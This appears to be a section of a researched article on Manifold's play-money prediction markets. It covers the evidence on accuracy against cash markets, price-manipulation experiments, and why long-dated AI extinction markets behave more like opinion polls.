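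### Play money against cash

The classic comparison of play money and cash comes from American football. In *Prediction Markets*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) recorded the last price before noon on game day for 208 professional games in the autumn of 2003 on TradeSports, where people bet cash, and NewsFutures, where they bet play money. The favourites on TradeSports won 65.9% of the time, and those on NewsFutures won 66.8%. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 43.9 percentage points with cash and 43.6 with play money. The standard error of the difference between the sites was 1.6 points, so the study could have missed a true advantage of about three points for either one.

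Play money on NewsFutures had some real value, because the richest players could bid it in monthly auctions for a few prizes worth several hundred dollars in total. In that respect it was closer to mana during the charity program than to mana today, and the study doesn't show how well people forecast when they can win nothing. Football is also a favorable test for play money, since the press covers every team and traders need to do little research of their own.

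Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suspected that two effects had cancelled out. Cash gives people more reason to look for information, but it also lets rich people bet a lot without being good forecasters. On a play-money site, people can become rich only by being right, so good forecasters have more influence on prices.

The second effect was weaker on Manifold, where users could buy mana or earn it in other ways. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a regular user's 2024 critique on the EA Forum, lists several of these ways, including asking popular questions, completing tasks that users had set for themselves, and betting on markets that stayed open after the answer was public. The charity program may have weakened the effect further, because a good forecaster who donated 10,000 mana had 10,000 less to bet with than an equally good forecaster who donated nothing.

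### How prices recovered from random bets

Rasooly and Rozzi's field experiment ran from December 2023 to April 2024, when 100 mana could still be donated as one dollar to charity. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In one group they bought YES shares until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought NO shares until it fell by five, and in the third they did nothing.

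The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the first two groups. Other traders only partly corrected the prices, and the gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. Within a week, they moved back by 33% of the push in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. Prices moved back by 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus and 23% in the others, though this difference was only marginally significant. Perhaps they recovered more in the Metaculus group because traders had a second estimate to check the price against.

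The follow-up used Sweepcash, which users could withdraw as dollars. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the researchers pushed prices up or down by four points in 110 markets, this time without a control group. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six. Manifold then suspended most of these markets. In the 89 with a seventh day of data, the gap had fallen to 3.5 points.

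Sweepcash prices seemed to recover faster, undoing about 42% of the push in six days, compared with 25% in a week for mana. But the margin of error on the Sweepcash figure runs from about 7% to 78%. The researchers also didn't assign the currencies at random. Manifold's staff chose which questions would have Sweepcash markets, and these markets tended to be busier. The second experiment also took place a year later and used smaller pushes. When Rasooly and Rozzi looked only at markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, mana markets undid 51% of the push and Sweepcash markets 43%. They concluded that changing the currency had no substantial effect on how easily someone could manipulate prices. Even without these flaws, the comparison would be between donations and cash, so it couldn't show whether donations work better than no reward at all.

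Quick recovery also doesn't show that a market is accurate. The market can return to a price that was already wrong, and a random push sometimes moves a price closer to the truth. Small pushes also barely worsen a Brier score. If the true chance of an event is p and the market's price is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². If the price was exactly right, a five-point push worsens the expected score by 0.05², or 0.0025, even if nobody corrects it. The differences between forecasting sites' scores are often much larger.

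### Manifold's record against its rivals

Manifold's prices were fairly well calibrated while the program was running. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, events priced near 40% had happened about 40% of the time as of November 2023. But *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a blogger's analysis, found that prices were on average about 8 points too high early in a market's life, about 6 points too high at the midpoint, and 1 point too high near the end.

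The site's best-known success was in forecasting the US midterm elections of November 2022. A user compared forecasting sites' probabilities on ten questions from the evening before the vote, and Manifold beat the real-money site PredictIt. Manifold later advertised that it had outperformed every other prediction market. But the user who ran the comparison warned that the ten results were highly correlated, and that the winner might simply have made the luckiest guess about how far the whole country would lean left or right.

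The 2024 election suggests this caution was justified. Another user, Benjamin Shindel, opened a Manifold market on whether the site would forecast that election better than Polymarket. After the vote, he wrote that Polymarket was likely to win because it had given Trump better odds in nearly every swing state and Republicans better odds in Senate races. He had not yet posted a final score. If Manifold's prices leaned somewhat to the left in both elections, it could have done well in 2022 and badly in 2024 without any change in its traders' skill or incentives.

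Metaculus, where nobody bets, has usually forecast more accurately than Manifold. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, from around early 2023, compared 64 questions open on both sites. The average Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus was ahead on 48 of them. The analyst worked for Metaculus, the questions had originated there, and many more people had forecast them there than on Manifold. The critique on the EA Forum cites a wider gap, 0.111 against 0.168, but those figures cover different questions. James Grugett replied that Manifold's 130,000 markets included many personal questions, which are harder to forecast than objective ones about science.

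In the annual forecasting contest run by Astral Codex Ten, Manifold placed in the 99.5th percentile for 2022, as Grugett pointed out. For 2023, according to *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, it did worse than a plain average of forecasts from the same number of people. Grugett said this result worried him. After the donation program launched, the rate for turning mana into donations stayed the same through both contest years, so donation value can't explain the decline.

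The most direct test of Manifold against a cash market would be an undergraduate thesis announced on Manifold in 2025. The student planned to pair at least 150 independent Manifold and Polymarket questions with identical rules and compare the prices a week before each outcome. An early plot of about 100 pairs included a few Manifold markets whose prices had barely moved for weeks because nobody was paying attention. As of September 2025 the student had not reported a result, and traders put the chance that Polymarket would prove significantly more accurate at 55%. Brier.fyi, built by wasabipesto, also compares forecasting platforms. In 2024 Grugett cited its predecessor, Calibration City, as evidence that Manifold generally beat Kalshi and Polymarket. A commenter on the thesis market looked at the same site in 2025 and thought Polymarket was ahead, but noted that the questions might differ.

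Research on other sites doesn't settle how much the size of the stakes matters. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found that PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, had a Brier score of 0.219 for the 2024 presidential race, worse than the 0.166 to 0.185 of four markets without such a limit. The scores correspond to giving Trump roughly a 53% chance on PredictIt and 57% to 59% elsewhere. Because a national race is a single event, this is only limited support for bigger stakes. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that a study by Clinton and Huang found the opposite ranking for the 2024 election cycle, with PredictIt's markets pointing to the right outcome 93% of the time, Kalshi's 78% and Polymarket's 67%. That measure doesn't account for how confident a forecast was, and it depends on which contests each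 site listed.

Play-money markets can evidently forecast well without donations. Hypermind (2026), which runs a play-money market, reported that its forecasts were about as accurate as those of Polymarket and Kalshi. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the result is consistent with the football study.

### Why extinction markets are a special case

AI was the most common topic in Rasooly and Rozzi's sample, with 103 of the 817 markets. Some of the most prominent AI questions on Manifold are about whether AI will wipe out humanity by a certain year, and the usual reasons to correct a wrong price don't apply to them.

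Suppose a market on human extinction closes in six years and a NO share costs 0.90 mana. A trader who spends 90 mana on 100 shares collects 100 mana if humanity survives, a return of (100/90)^(1/6) − 1, or about 1.8% a year. During the charity program, the trader could instead have donated the 90 mana and sent $0.90 to charity immediately. Waiting six years would have raised the donation to $1.00, but only if the program and its rate had lasted. The 2024 rate change reduced the donation value of 100 mana to 10 cents, and users can no longer donate mana.

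A YES share pays only when nobody is left to collect. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this pushes traders toward NO. A YES buyer can still profit by selling at a higher price before the market closes, but that is a bet on other traders' opinions.

NO therefore pays in every future in which anyone can use mana. A trader who cares only about mana should decide what to pay for NO based on how long they have to wait for the payout, regardless of how likely they think extinction is. In mid-2023, a Manifold market put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 at about 25%. NO shares at 0.75 offered a return of roughly 4.5% a year. Someone certain that humanity would survive, but who could earn more than that on other markets, had no financial reason to buy NO and push the probability down. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* concluded that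 such markets behave more like opinion polls.

Manifold's own writer partly agreed. In the comments on *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS*, the writer conceded that markets on existential risk were much less reliable than others and worried about how many YES shares one user held. But the writer thought the 25% price was reasonably representative of users' beliefs, and that play money helped here because traders could care more about finding the truth than about making a profit. The writer believed such a market would never work with real money. If that is right, donation value made extinction forecasts worse, since it gave traders a better use for their mana than stating an honest opinion. But the argument depends on traders being honest, and the price is a poor measure of users' opinions because it gives the most weight to those with the most mana.

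*Manifold Markets isn't very good* complains that a few very rich users held the price of some extinction markets at the level they wanted, even though this was practically guaranteed to lose them mana. They may have wanted to draw attention to the risk. At the old donation rate, each 10,000 mana lost this way cost charity $100, which should have discouraged some of them. But someone who believes that AI threatens humanity might consider that money well spent.

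### Loans as a partial remedy

Slow returns distort prices on any distant question. *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a Manifold market where traders gave a wrestler with no political experience a 9% chance of becoming president. A user who staked 1,000 mana against him would have lowered the price to only 2% and earned 35 mana after two and a half years. The post proposed that Manifold give each user an interest-free loan of 10 mana for every market, usable only in that market. If all roughly 200 users had bet their loans against the wrestler, the price would have fallen to about 1%.

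Manifold was offering loans of 20 mana by March 2022. A loan keeps the trader's own mana free for other bets during a long wait, but the reward is still tiny. A 20-mana loan buys about 22 NO shares at 0.90 each and earns 2.2 mana after six years, or two cents for charity. William Kiely, a user who replied to Austin and harsimony's application, wrote that it usually made no sense to bet more than the loan, so many questions weren't worth the time to evaluate. Manifold's later loans were more generous, and according to the critique on the EA Forum, it is plausible but undemonstrated that they improved long-term forecasts. Even generous loans don't help a YES buyer who expects to be dead when the market pays.

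### Other questions about AI

James Grugett defended the site by saying that it had more than 1,000 questions on AI safety alone, and that good forecasts on all of them would be a valuable service. Most of the problems with extinction markets don't affect questions that close within a year and have answers people will live to see. The harder problem for these questions is attracting traders. *AI Doom Markets*, a list of markets on AI disasters, warns that many of them are illiquid, and Rasooly and Rozzi found that prices recover more slowly where there are fewer traders.

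In May 2023, Manifold users bet on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing one that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Traders who knew nothing about it quickly pushed the price down from 50% to 10%. People who had heard of the statement then bought YES, and some outsiders worked out from their bets that something was coming. One trader who had confronted an insider staked more than 150,000 mana, worth $1,500 to charity. The statement appeared on 30 May. But a few insiders had agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying shares at low prices. The prospect of profit gave them a reason both to bet on what they knew and to hide it. None of the traders quoted in Manifold's account mentioned charity.

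No study appears to have compared AI forecasts before and after the 2024 rate change. Rasooly and Rozzi's hourly price data could be a starting point, since it covers some markets past the April announcement, but they did not compare the two periods. Manifold also reduced bonuses and stopped its routine loans that spring, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of those changes with that of the rate change. For extinction markets, even the expected direction of the effect is unclear. Once donations were worth less, donors had less reason to avoid bets on NO that take a long time to pay out, which should have lowered the stated risk. But a rich user also gave up less in donations by holding the price up.
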